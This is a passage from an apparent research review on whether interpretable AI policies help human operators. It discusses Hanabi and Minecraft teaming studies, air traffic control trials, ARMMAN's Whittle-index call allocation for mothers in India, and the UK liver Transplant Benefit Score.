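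Each of 29 adults played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They didn't know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including those about trust and understanding. The exception was the question about mental workload. Some players found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it.

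Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and their totals over three games were higher with Other-Play (57, 68 and 70) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35). All three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The 19 more experienced players also rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did, although the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

One likely reason is that Other-Play can develop private conventions. Some versions use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, a convention a person would need many games to work out. An ambulance team might similarly move one vehicle as a cue for another, and a dispatcher would see only a pointless journey.

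Chen and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people trust reinforcement learning agents less even when the agents perform better, but the scores don't show better performance. The players also never saw SmartBot's rules or Other-Play's network, so the experiment tested whether a partner's behaviour made sense to them, not whether reading its policy helped.

A network can behave in ways that people like. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 241 people with two of eight agents. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to networks trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions. SmartBot and Other-Play got similar ratings in this study, so the earlier preference between them may not be robust.

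Game scores predicted these ratings poorly. When an agent that played at random was excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, 43% were for cards it could have identified as unplayable from the information it had. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that merely look bad, or explaining such moves in advance. Training agents to avoid them could reduce performance if the odd-looking move was the best one.

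*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, partly using responses from 94 Hanabi players. Better questionnaires can measure more precisely how much people like a partner, but they can't show whether that liking is warranted.

### Predicting what the system will do

The evidence for readable policies is better when studies test whether people can predict what a policy will do. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. Participants worked out by hand what each policy would do in five situations. They finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the neural network, and rated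 both as more usable and interpretable.

The researchers had already simplified the network's weights to spare people the arithmetic. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task. Chen and colleagues cite this study as empirical evidence that trees are easier to comprehend. The study supports that claim in terms of effort, but the researchers tested ratings and times, not whether people made fewer mistakes.

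The tree was also a good policy, averaging 499.5 points out of 500. But in the LunarLander game, the readable tree averaged −88 and the best network 88, so being able to trace the tree perfectly would only make it easier for an operator to follow a bad policy.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested prediction during a task instead of on paper. Their 48 participants watched a person and a robot build a house together in the video game Minecraft, and the researchers interrupted every two minutes with questions. Each participant watched one episode without an explanation, one with a short phrase stating what the robot was doing, and one with the robot's decision tree, with its current path highlighted.

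Both the phrase and the tree helped people understand how the robot was deciding. Compared with no explanation, only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the robot would do next. Neither helped them perceive the current situation, which they could already see on the video.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily help people correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model only made predictions, so the experiments did not test reinforcement learning or allocation decisions.

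Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone given a model saw the same predicted price, with small exceptions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two facts or all eight and whether its formula was visible. The visible two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

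People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ten ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model did (p = 0.5). This was under-reliance, because people would have done better on average by accepting the model's prices.

A flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms tested whether people would catch the model's errors. The model's price was much too high, with the second and third bathrooms alone adding $700,000. People who could see the formula relied too much on the model here and corrected its price less than people who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than those who had one.

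The later experiments help to explain why:

| Experiment | What changed | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | – | Less correction |
| 2 (750 people) | Prices closer to the US average | Less correction |
| 3 (1,000 people) | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 (800 people), without a warning | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Less correction |
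| 4, with a warning | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people who guessed the model's price accurately may also have anchored on a figure that was too high.

The third experiment used another measure of reliance, *weight of advice*:

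weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave to predictions did not differ significantly between the visible model that used two facts and the hidden model that used eight. Attributing the hidden model's prices to a human expert also did not change how closely people followed them.

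A visible formula did not help people correct the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments. It did help the researchers, who could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and chose the unusual flats for that reason. They had time to study the model as a whole, while the participants were judging one flat after another. An ambulance service might also gain more from having an engineer read the policy before launch than from showing it to dispatchers with every order.

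### Working together against the clock

In a second experiment, Paleja and colleagues measured how well people and the robot performed together. Thirty people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft each worked with the robot to build a house as fast as they could, once with each kind of explanation. The house needed 89 objects. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build.

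The robot used two hand-designed trees with four leaves each. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used this to choose the robot's action. The displayed trees were the robot's actual policy, so any harm from showing them could not be due to unfaithful explanations.

The researchers divided the participants by how fast they had built the house alone. The 13 slower builders, whom the paper calls novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation. The tree did not speed them up, and they were significantly slower with it than with the phrase. The 17 faster builders took longer with an explanation than without one. They were also slower when the screen showed both trees than when it showed only the one that chose the robot's action.

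Overall, participants still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation. Someone relying only on these ratings would have favoured the tree, even though it slowed the faster builders down.

Paleja and colleagues think the faster builders already knew roughly what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it distracted them more than it helped. This is plausible, but the difference between novices and experts needs confirmation, because the groups are small and the researchers used the participants' own building times to decide where to divide them. The result does show that a tree can be tiny, faithful and useful for prediction without speeding up the work.

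### Controllers and dispatchers

Few recent experiments involve working operators, and none isolates how a readable policy affects operators' decisions. The closest is *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which real controllers thought aloud while watching two programs direct simulated air traffic. One program, Hawk, follows rules and plans one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the routes of many aircraft together. For both, the screen highlighted the other aircraft that had constrained the decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

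The controllers used these displays to criticise the programs in detail. Hawk treated one aircraft as a hazard because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that they would have returned to its own route. They generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon, and one comment on Falcon's complete plans was "it is a lot to interpret".

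Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers judge whether to trust a program, but does not guarantee that they will trust it. Controllers often judged the programs to fall short of professional standards, and became more negative when they saw a fault again, which is sensible if the fault is real. These findings are preliminary because they come from the controllers' spoken comments, and the study did not measure whether the objections were right or whether controllers would have raised them without the displays.

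Operators may also accept advice because it resembles what they would have done anyway. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* distinguishes whether advice matches a controller's own approach from whether the controller understands it, since either can be true without the other. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli varied both in simulations with 34 controllers. The degree of match affected how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft and how they responded to the advice. According to SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, the system combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, so the evidence is relevant here. But familiar advice can be wrong, and a policy that only repeats an operator's habits can't improve on them.

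*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment with 35 emergency care providers that compared an AI summary of the patient's information with a summary plus recommendations. Providers made better decisions about life-saving interventions when they received both, though some worried that the recommendations might be wrong or bias their judgement. The experiment did not test whether people should be able to read the model behind the recommendations.

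Research on ambulance dispatch is at an earlier stage. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed staff who send specialist teams to the most serious emergencies. The researchers identified three main steps in the work and were still asking whether, where and how an AI system might help.

### From games to a control room

None of these experiments shows that being able to read a policy helps operators make better allocation decisions. They do suggest that a small decision tree would help a dispatcher predict the next order, but whether she would use that ability well depends on conditions that the experiments mostly lacked.

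Reading an explanation probably takes dispatchers' attention from other work, as it did for the Minecraft players, and a delay can harm a patient. It would be safer to show one line, such as "moving A because North has no cover", and open the full tree only on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's details until someone asks for them, and warning users about unusual cases. Their other suggestion, that people record their own judgement first, would be harder when a call is waiting, but it might suit decisions that allow a few minutes, such as planning the next day's operations.

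Unlike most of the participants who priced flats, the dispatcher who has heard about the closed bridge already knows what is unusual about her case. The group that received a warning is a closer match, and seeing the formula did not significantly help that group either. But a flat's price doesn't depend on how other agents react to an override. The dispatcher needs to predict where B and C will go if she keeps A at Central, and none of these experiments tested that. A readable policy might help more with that prediction, although a preview of the fleet's next moves might help just as much.

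Experience with the system could matter too. Most participants had worked with their artificial partner for a few hours at most, while dispatchers might use the same system for years. Hanabi scores improved between the first three games and the next three, which suggests that people adapt. With practice, a dispatcher might read a familiar tree at a glance, or learn to anticipate a network's recommendations without reading an explanation. In *Trustworthy AI*, a study of British air traffic control, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) argue that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of such programs. They also want explanations that connect a program's behaviour to the circumstances in which controllers encounter it.

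A direct test would give dispatchers the same recommendations with and without a readable policy, include some wrong ones, and record which they override and how long patients wait. The test would have to be large. Suppose dispatchers catch 40% of errors with a black-box network and 60% with a readable decision tree. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 95 wrong recommendations. If the system is right 90% of the time, that means about 950 recommendations per group, and more if each dispatcher judges many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Researchers could save time by adding errors, but dispatchers who see the system fail often may watch it more closely than they would at work.

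## What happened when a priority index was used in the field?

Most of the methods described so far have run only in simulators or games, but a health programme in India used an *index policy* for years. An index policy gives each candidate one priority number and serves those with the highest numbers first. From 2022, the non-profit ARMMAN used one to decide which pregnant women and new mothers its health workers should phone.

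### One number for each person

The model behind the policy is the *restless bandit*. In the classic bandit problem, a slot machine stays the same while nobody plays it. In a restless bandit, the machines keep changing, just as a woman may stop listening to health messages whether or not anyone phones her. Each person is a small Markov process with a state (listening or not), two possible actions (call or wait) and a probability of each next state. With N people and K calls a week, the only link between them is the budget:

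a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N ≤ K

Here aᵢ is 1 if person i gets a call and 0 otherwise. Allocating monitoring devices in Tec and colleagues' simulated maternity ward is a similar problem. The model assumes that calling one woman does not affect whether another listens. It does not fit ambulances, because they have to coordinate.

Even so, 7,668 women with two states each have 2⁷⁶⁶⁸ joint states, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best policy in general. In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that scores each person separately. Suppose the planner receives a subsidy *m* every time she leaves someone alone. The *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy at which waiting is as good as calling:

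W(s) = smallest m for which Q_m(s, wait) = Q_m(s, call)

Q_m is the expected discounted return, including the subsidies. Suppose a woman who listens earns a reward of 1, only next week counts, and the discount factor is 0.9. The index is then 0.9 times the increase in her chance of listening:

| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | With a call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
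| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

If there is time for only one call, A gets it. A planner who ranked the women by risk alone would call C first because she is the least likely to listen, even though a call would help her least.

The full index also counts later weeks. If calls affect only women who are not listening, the index of such a woman is

W = γ × gain ÷ (1 − γ × (p − q))

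where γ is the discount factor, p is the chance that she keeps listening once she has started, and q is the chance that she starts without a call. Suppose a call raises woman D's chance from 0.6 to 0.9, but she listens in 60% of weeks anyway, whatever she did the week before. Her index is 0.27. A call raises woman E's chance only from 0.1 to 0.3, but once she starts listening, she has a 90% chance of continuing each week. Her index is 0.18 ÷ 0.28 = 0.64, so she comes first, even though the call does less for her next week.

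Serving the people with the highest indices is usually close to optimal when there are many people. The guarantee requires indexability, which means that if waiting is best in a state, it remains best when the subsidy rises.

### A pilot with 23,003 women

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends women automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care until a year after the birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening and to deal with their complaints, but they can reach only a small share of participants each week. ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged in any week she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

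*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend"), the project that built the index policy. The project ran from 2020 to 2025 and served more than 350,000 mothers. It began with risk prediction in *Missed calls, Automated Calls and Health Support*, for which Nishtala, Kamarthi and colleagues (2020) analysed the call records of over 300,000 women to identify those who might not engage. But a list of high-risk women can be far longer than the staff can handle, and it doesn't show whom to phone in a given week. The team therefore switched to a restless bandit, as *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) explains.

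The index requires four probabilities for each woman: her chance of engaging next week from either state, with and without a call. Few women had ever received a call, so the researchers grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by their behavior without calls, then pooled the data in each cluster to estimate one set of probabilities. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, assigned each new woman to a cluster using registration details such as age, education and income. The ranking used a table of 80 numbers, one for each state in each cluster.

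In April 2021 the researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. For seven weeks, health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups, without knowing which group a woman belonged to. The women to be called were selected using the index in one group and in order of enrolment ("round robin") in the other. Women in the third group got a call only if they asked for one.

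| Group | Women | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction compared with no calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 7,668 | 622 | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Round robin | 7,668 | 101 | 5.2% | 0.740 |

The group without calls had 1,944 engagement drops. For each week, the researchers calculated how far the number of engaged women had fallen since the start, then added up the weekly figures. A woman who stops listening for three weeks therefore counts three times, and one who starts listening cancels out one who stops. The index and round-robin groups each received about 1,575 calls, which added roughly 0.4 weeks of listening per call under the index and 0.06 under round robin.

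The index led to 28.3% fewer drops than round robin (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues count this as significant at the 10% level, but it does not meet the usual 5% threshold. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence for well-chosen calls over no calls than for the index over round robin.

A much simpler rule may also achieve part of the index policy's advantage. In the first week, all of the index policy's calls went to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of the round-robin calls. Taking turns among the women who didn't listen the previous week would also have directed every call to non-listeners, but the pilot didn't test this rule. The index was more selective than that rule, since its first-week calls all went to four of the 40 clusters.

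### Training for the list instead of the forecast

The pilot used *two-stage learning*, in which engineers first make the predictions as accurate as possible and then calculate the indices from them. Because the more accurate forecast can lead to the worse decision, as with the spare ambulance, *decision-focused learning* instead trains the predictive model to produce good decisions. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a version for the Whittle index:

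1. A neural network predicts the four probabilities for each woman from her registration details.
2. The program calculates her index.
3. It selects the women with the highest indices.
4. It estimates from past records how much listening those calls would have produced.
5. It adjusts the network to increase that estimate.

The third step causes a problem for the fifth. A tiny change in one woman's index usually leaves the list unchanged, so the program can't compute which way to adjust the network. During training, the researchers therefore give each woman a probability of being chosen that rises smoothly with her index. They also need to know how the index changes with each predicted probability. Calling and waiting are equally good at the index value, so the index can be defined by a set of linear equations that the program can differentiate.

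In the fourth step, the past records come from a different calling policy, so the program gives more weight to records in which the staff did what the new policy would probably have done. Using records of 639 women, with 18 calls a week for seven weeks, the researchers estimated that women would hear about 50 more messages under decision-focused learning than with no calls. The estimated gain under two-stage learning was about 15 messages, no more than from choosing women at random.

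In a 2022 field trial, described in *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues divided 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000. In two of the groups, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, and each group used a different policy to choose whom to call. Both policies used the same kind of neural network and ranked women by the Whittle index, so they differed only in how the researchers had trained the network.

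| Training method | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction compared with no calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

Only one method differed significantly from no calls, but this alone does not establish a difference between the two methods. If outcomes varied about equally in all three groups, the published results imply a p-value of roughly 0.12 for the direct comparison. Women did listen for an average of 17 seconds longer after a decision-focused call, compared with 7 seconds longer after a two-stage call, a significant difference. But the two methods selected different women to call, some of whom might have started listening more anyway.

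The decision-focused network's predicted probabilities were off by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.25 for the two-stage network. For the women who would have benefited most, it was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.35 against 0.37. Of the women it selected, 41% were among the true top candidates, compared with 22% for the two-stage network. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the "true" probabilities from a few weeks of behaviour per woman.

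### Who benefited from the calls?

*Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*, by Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, re-examined the 9,000-woman trial because nobody had validated its significance tests. Standard tests assume that each woman's result is independent of the others'. An index policy breaks this assumption because whether one woman gets a call depends partly on how the others rank.

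The new method compares the women who received calls with the women in the no-call group whom the same policy would have chosen. This excludes women who would never have received a call, since they add only noise. In simulated trials, its confidence intervals were often about a third as wide as the old method's.

In the real trial, the improvement was smaller because 60% of each group received a call. Over ten weeks, the average effect of all 1,800 decision-focused calls was only borderline significant. It was clearly positive for women phoned in the first one, two, three, four or five weeks. Early two-stage calls also had a significant effect once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. This pattern makes sense if the best candidates are called first. It also suggests that a good ranking matters most when calls are scarce, since a service that can phone almost everyone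 gains little from choosing the order well.

ARMMAN's goal is healthier mothers and babies, and listening is a means to that. An earlier survey, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024), did not establish a significant effect on health knowledge or behaviour. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested for these effects again with 34,453 women, randomly assigned to decision-focused calls or no calls. After the births, interviewers who didn't know each woman's group surveyed 701 women who had answered a health worker's call and 850 women from the no-call group whom the policy would have chosen.

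Of about 22 questions, the researchers highlight three. These are the results for women who registered in the first two of the study's three months:

| Question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight, scored as correct | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

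Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three improvements as statistically significant, but the iron result doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. With 22 questions, about one p-value would fall below 5% by chance even if the calls did nothing. A strict correction for this would require a p-value of about 0.002, which none of the three meets. Women who registered in the third month showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that these women already listened more, so the calls had less effect.

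The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. The researchers treat it as a measure of the mother's knowledge, but 99% of both groups said they knew the weight. An answer counted as correct if the weight was 2.5 kg or more, so the question may instead measure how many babies had a healthy weight.

The groups were not entirely comparable either. The first group included only women who had picked up the health worker's call, while the second included women who might not have picked up. Women who answer calls may also be more likely to take their pills. The researchers matched women with similar indices, but this may not remove the difference. The earlier survey had included everyone selected for a call, which made the comparison fairer but any effect harder to detect.

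Even if the calls changed behaviour, this study doesn't show that choosing women by the index worked better than choosing them at random, because its comparison group received no calls.

### What a health worker could read

Each week the system sent the list of women to a mobile app, which divided the calls among health workers according to their availability. The list followed a simple principle, which was to phone the women whose listening should increase most as a result. Anyone with access to the indices could check that the system had followed it.

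The reason for a particular index is harder to find. If a health worker asks why one woman is on the list and her neighbour isn't, an engineer could reply that the predicted effect of a call is larger for the first woman. But a neural network with two hidden layers produced that prediction from her age, income, education and other details, and nobody can easily tell how those details led to it. In the pilot, the equivalent step was the random forest's choice of cluster.

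Decision-focused learning also makes the predictions less meaningful, because it rewards the network for numbers that lead to a good list, even if they are poor forecasts. If the network gives a woman a 20% chance of listening without a call and 50% with one, a health worker might take these as accurate forecasts and explain the choice to call her by that difference. This explanation becomes less reliable, even though the ranking may improve.

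Google's *Making every call count*, a public account of the project, describes the model as identifying the participants "most at risk" of disengaging. That was the aim in 2020, but the index instead ranks women by how much a call should help them. As woman C shows, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit can produce opposite orders. Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, studied the use of an AI system of this kind in an Indian maternal health programme and found complications in deciding who benefits, when to intervene and how people and the system should work together.

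None of the trials tested whether readability helped, for example by showing one group of health workers the reasons for the list and another group only the names. They compared the index with making no calls or calling people in round-robin order, and compared one way of training a network with another. The trials also didn't compare the index with deep MARL, so they don't show whether a team of networks would have found better candidates. However, when people are linked only by a budget, such a team has little coordination to learn.

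### Changing whom the index favours

The index treats every listener as equally valuable. When Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, interviewed ARMMAN's staff, they learned that the system gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. The staff considered this a mistake, because lower-risk mothers have other sources of help. (Boehmer and colleagues, by contrast, cite research that found the deployed policy prioritised the most vulnerable.)

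The researchers tried changing the rewards by hand, giving low-risk women the same reward whether or not they listened, so that phoning them would gain nothing. In a simulation based on 2,127 women, this left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of ever receiving a call. The index still gave priority to whoever would respond best, so the same high-risk women kept coming first.

Their alternative, WHIRL, lets a manager give an instruction for whole groups, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3". The software rewrites the past ten weeks of call records to follow the instruction, choosing at random among the eligible women. It then searches for rewards that would make the index policy reproduce those calls, a technique called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It simulates the new policy and shows the manager who would gain and lose calls, so she can approve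 it or try another instruction.

With WHIRL, only seven high-risk women had no chance of a call. Under one instruction, calls to mothers without their own phones rose by 54%, but their listening rose by only 1%. The method also makes the index harder to explain, because each woman can now have her own learned reward for each state. The manager can read the instruction and the simulated results, but can't easily see why one woman's listening counts for more than another's. The researchers had not yet deployed WHIRL.

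*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets staff state the goal in ordinary English. Google's Gemini Pro, a language model, turns the request into short candidate formulas for the reward. The software trains a policy for each formula in a simulator and reports which groups of women listen. Gemini Pro then picks the formula whose results best match the request and uses it as an example for the next round.

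The researchers tested 16 requests in simulation, using data from 7,668 mothers. They had written a formula for each request in advance and didn't give it to the language model. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a policy trained on the researchers' formula scores 1, the system averaged 0.93. A policy that valued all listeners equally averaged 0.57.

This system uses deep reinforcement learning (PPO) to train neural networks that select who gets a call, instead of calculating Whittle indices. Staff can check the formula that defines the system's goal, but not how the networks make their selections.

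Checking the formula is still worthwhile. One request was to favour the oldest mothers. With *s* equal to 1 for a woman who is listening and 0 otherwise, these were the formulas:

| Source | Reward | Value of an oldest-group listener compared with any other |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.1s + 2s × (oldest group) | 21 times |
| Language model, first attempt | 0.6s + 0.4s × (oldest group) | 1.7 times |
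| Language model, after revision | s + 0.2s × (oldest group) | 1.2 times |

The language model identified the right group, but its revision moved further from the intended weight. A manager who wanted to strongly favour older mothers could see from the last formula that it didn't do so. For a vaguer request to help "technically challenged" mothers, the revised formula favoured women who both used their husband's phone and had registered through certain organisations, a condition the researchers had not intended. Behari and colleagues expect that health experts would have to clarify such requests and monitor which groups benefit.

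## Is a published scoring formula enough for people to understand an allocation?

Some public services use formulas and written rules to allocate donor livers and housing. Neither field uses deep MARL, but outsiders can examine the rules in both, so these cases offer a test of whether people understand rules they can read.

### How the UK offers donor livers

Until 2018, a donor liver in the UK went first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, then began offering livers nationally to named patients. For most of them, the order comes from the Transplant Benefit Score:

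score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

A patient expected to live 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. The highest-scoring patient gets the first offer, and if that patient declines, the offer passes to the patient with the next-highest score.

Statisticians estimated both survival figures from past patients' records using regression models, which give each input a fixed weight. Of the inputs, 21 describe the recipient and 7 describe the donor. They include both people's ages, the number of tumours and whether the liver is whole or split, according to an NHS Blood and Transplant presentation on the scheme. Someone with a calculator and enough time could work out the score, but few doctors or patients could do it in their heads.

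The scheme's designers report good results. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared registry data from before the change with data from the first two years after it. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

This comparison had no control group, and the service began offering livers nationally at the same time as it introduced the score. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an essay by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, suggests that some of the gain may have come from reaching very sick patients in regions that previously had fewer livers. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the scheme as a whole than for the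 formula.

### Why younger patients score lower

On its public page, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service explains that the scheme helps to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. A reader might expect this to favour the young, who have more years to gain. The five-year limit removes most of that advantage, as two invented patients show:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
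|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 15 years |
| Lifetime gain | 37.6 years | 14.3 years |
| Gain within five years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The younger patient would gain far more life, but survival after the fifth year isn't counted. Both patients reach that limit with a transplant, so their ranking depends only on how long they would survive without one. In this example, a ten-year limit would still put the older patient first, by 9.3 years to 7.6. The order changes only when the limit exceeds about 17 years. The designers chose five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer ones.

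In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. They used the patients' real ages and blood results, with representative synthetic data for the other inputs. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the UK's standard measure of severity, but their median scores were very different:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
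| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by 598 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one. Narayanan and colleagues note that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so almost every group gets a similar figure for the post-transplant half of the formula. In practice, the score therefore mostly measures need, although it is called a measure of benefit.

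Ranking by need can be defended. If the older patient will die within nine months and the younger one can safely wait for another liver, offering this one to the older patient may save both. Death rates also became similar across age groups after the scheme began. But the formula compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, and leaves out the effect of waiting on a patient who is repeatedly passed over. In the Edinburgh model, many younger patients needed a severity score above 60 before an offer became likely, while some older patients could become likely to get one with a score below 49, the minimum for joining the list. The predictions may also be wrong, because the follow-up was short and the waiting-list data were biased.

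A patient group foresaw the problem in 2015, before the scheme started, and warned the service that a five-year cap would understate the benefit to younger patients. The group could work this out from a description of what the formula would predict, without knowing the weights. Narayanan and colleagues argue that what a formula predicts, its *target*, often matters more for fairness than its inputs, although public explanations concentrate on the inputs. For example, the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, introduces the score to patients as a combination of information about the donor and other facts.

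Readable inputs can also mislead because an input's name doesn't always show what it stands for. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, note that a patient's hepatitis C status may partly stand in for drug use or future drinking. People care what an input stands for. In the paper's survey of 172 UK adults, 76.5% thought that predictions of lower alcohol use should count in liver allocation, while only 24.7% thought the same of predictions of lower criminality.

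### An error that no single weight reveals

The score had a second fault. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, showed that the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival lowers a patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

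Rudin's argument for readable models is that people notice such errors in them. These were readable regression models, but the designers had fitted one set to patients with cancer and another to patients without it. A simplified, invented version shows how the error can hide:

```
Without cancer: days = 1,000 - 40 x severity
With cancer:    days = 1,100 - 15 x severity - 100 x tumours
```

The formula predicts 600 days for a patient with a severity of 10 and no cancer, but 850 days for the same patient with one tumour. A doctor who checked each weight would find nothing wrong, because neither line contains a weight for having cancer and every weight has a sensible sign, since more severe disease and more tumours both shorten life. To find the fault, the doctor would have to put the same patient through both lines.

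The patients with and without cancer in the data probably differed in other ways. A reader's comment under the essay summarises a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who point out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That may explain why the cancer patients lived longer on the list, but it doesn't justify predicting that a particular patient would live longer if she also had a tumour.

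### What a probe can find

People can also study a formula by changing its inputs and watching the result. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed. According to a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation that Narayanan and colleagues summarise, her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. By changing the inputs, she saw how strongly the score depended on age.

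Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the inscrutability of algorithms is a myth. They argue that people can understand how a system behaves without understanding its internals, especially when a patient cares only about her own case. Meredith's experience supports this argument, which would apply equally to a neural network. Her experience also makes the service's refusal to explain look worse, because she could understand the part that mattered to her.

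A probe, however, reveals only the effects of changes that someone thinks to try. Changing one of the 28 inputs at a time takes little work, but there are 378 pairs of inputs, and some faults might appear only when three inputs change together. Anyone with the calculator could have switched a patient from "no cancer" to "cancer", but they would first have had to suspect a problem. Narayanan and colleagues write that the cancer fault could be detected only by simulating a patient population, which is much more work than checking one's own score.

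A patient also cannot tell from her score whether she will get a liver. That depends on which donors die and who else is waiting, and the calculator includes neither. A score of 900 might be enough one month and too low the next.

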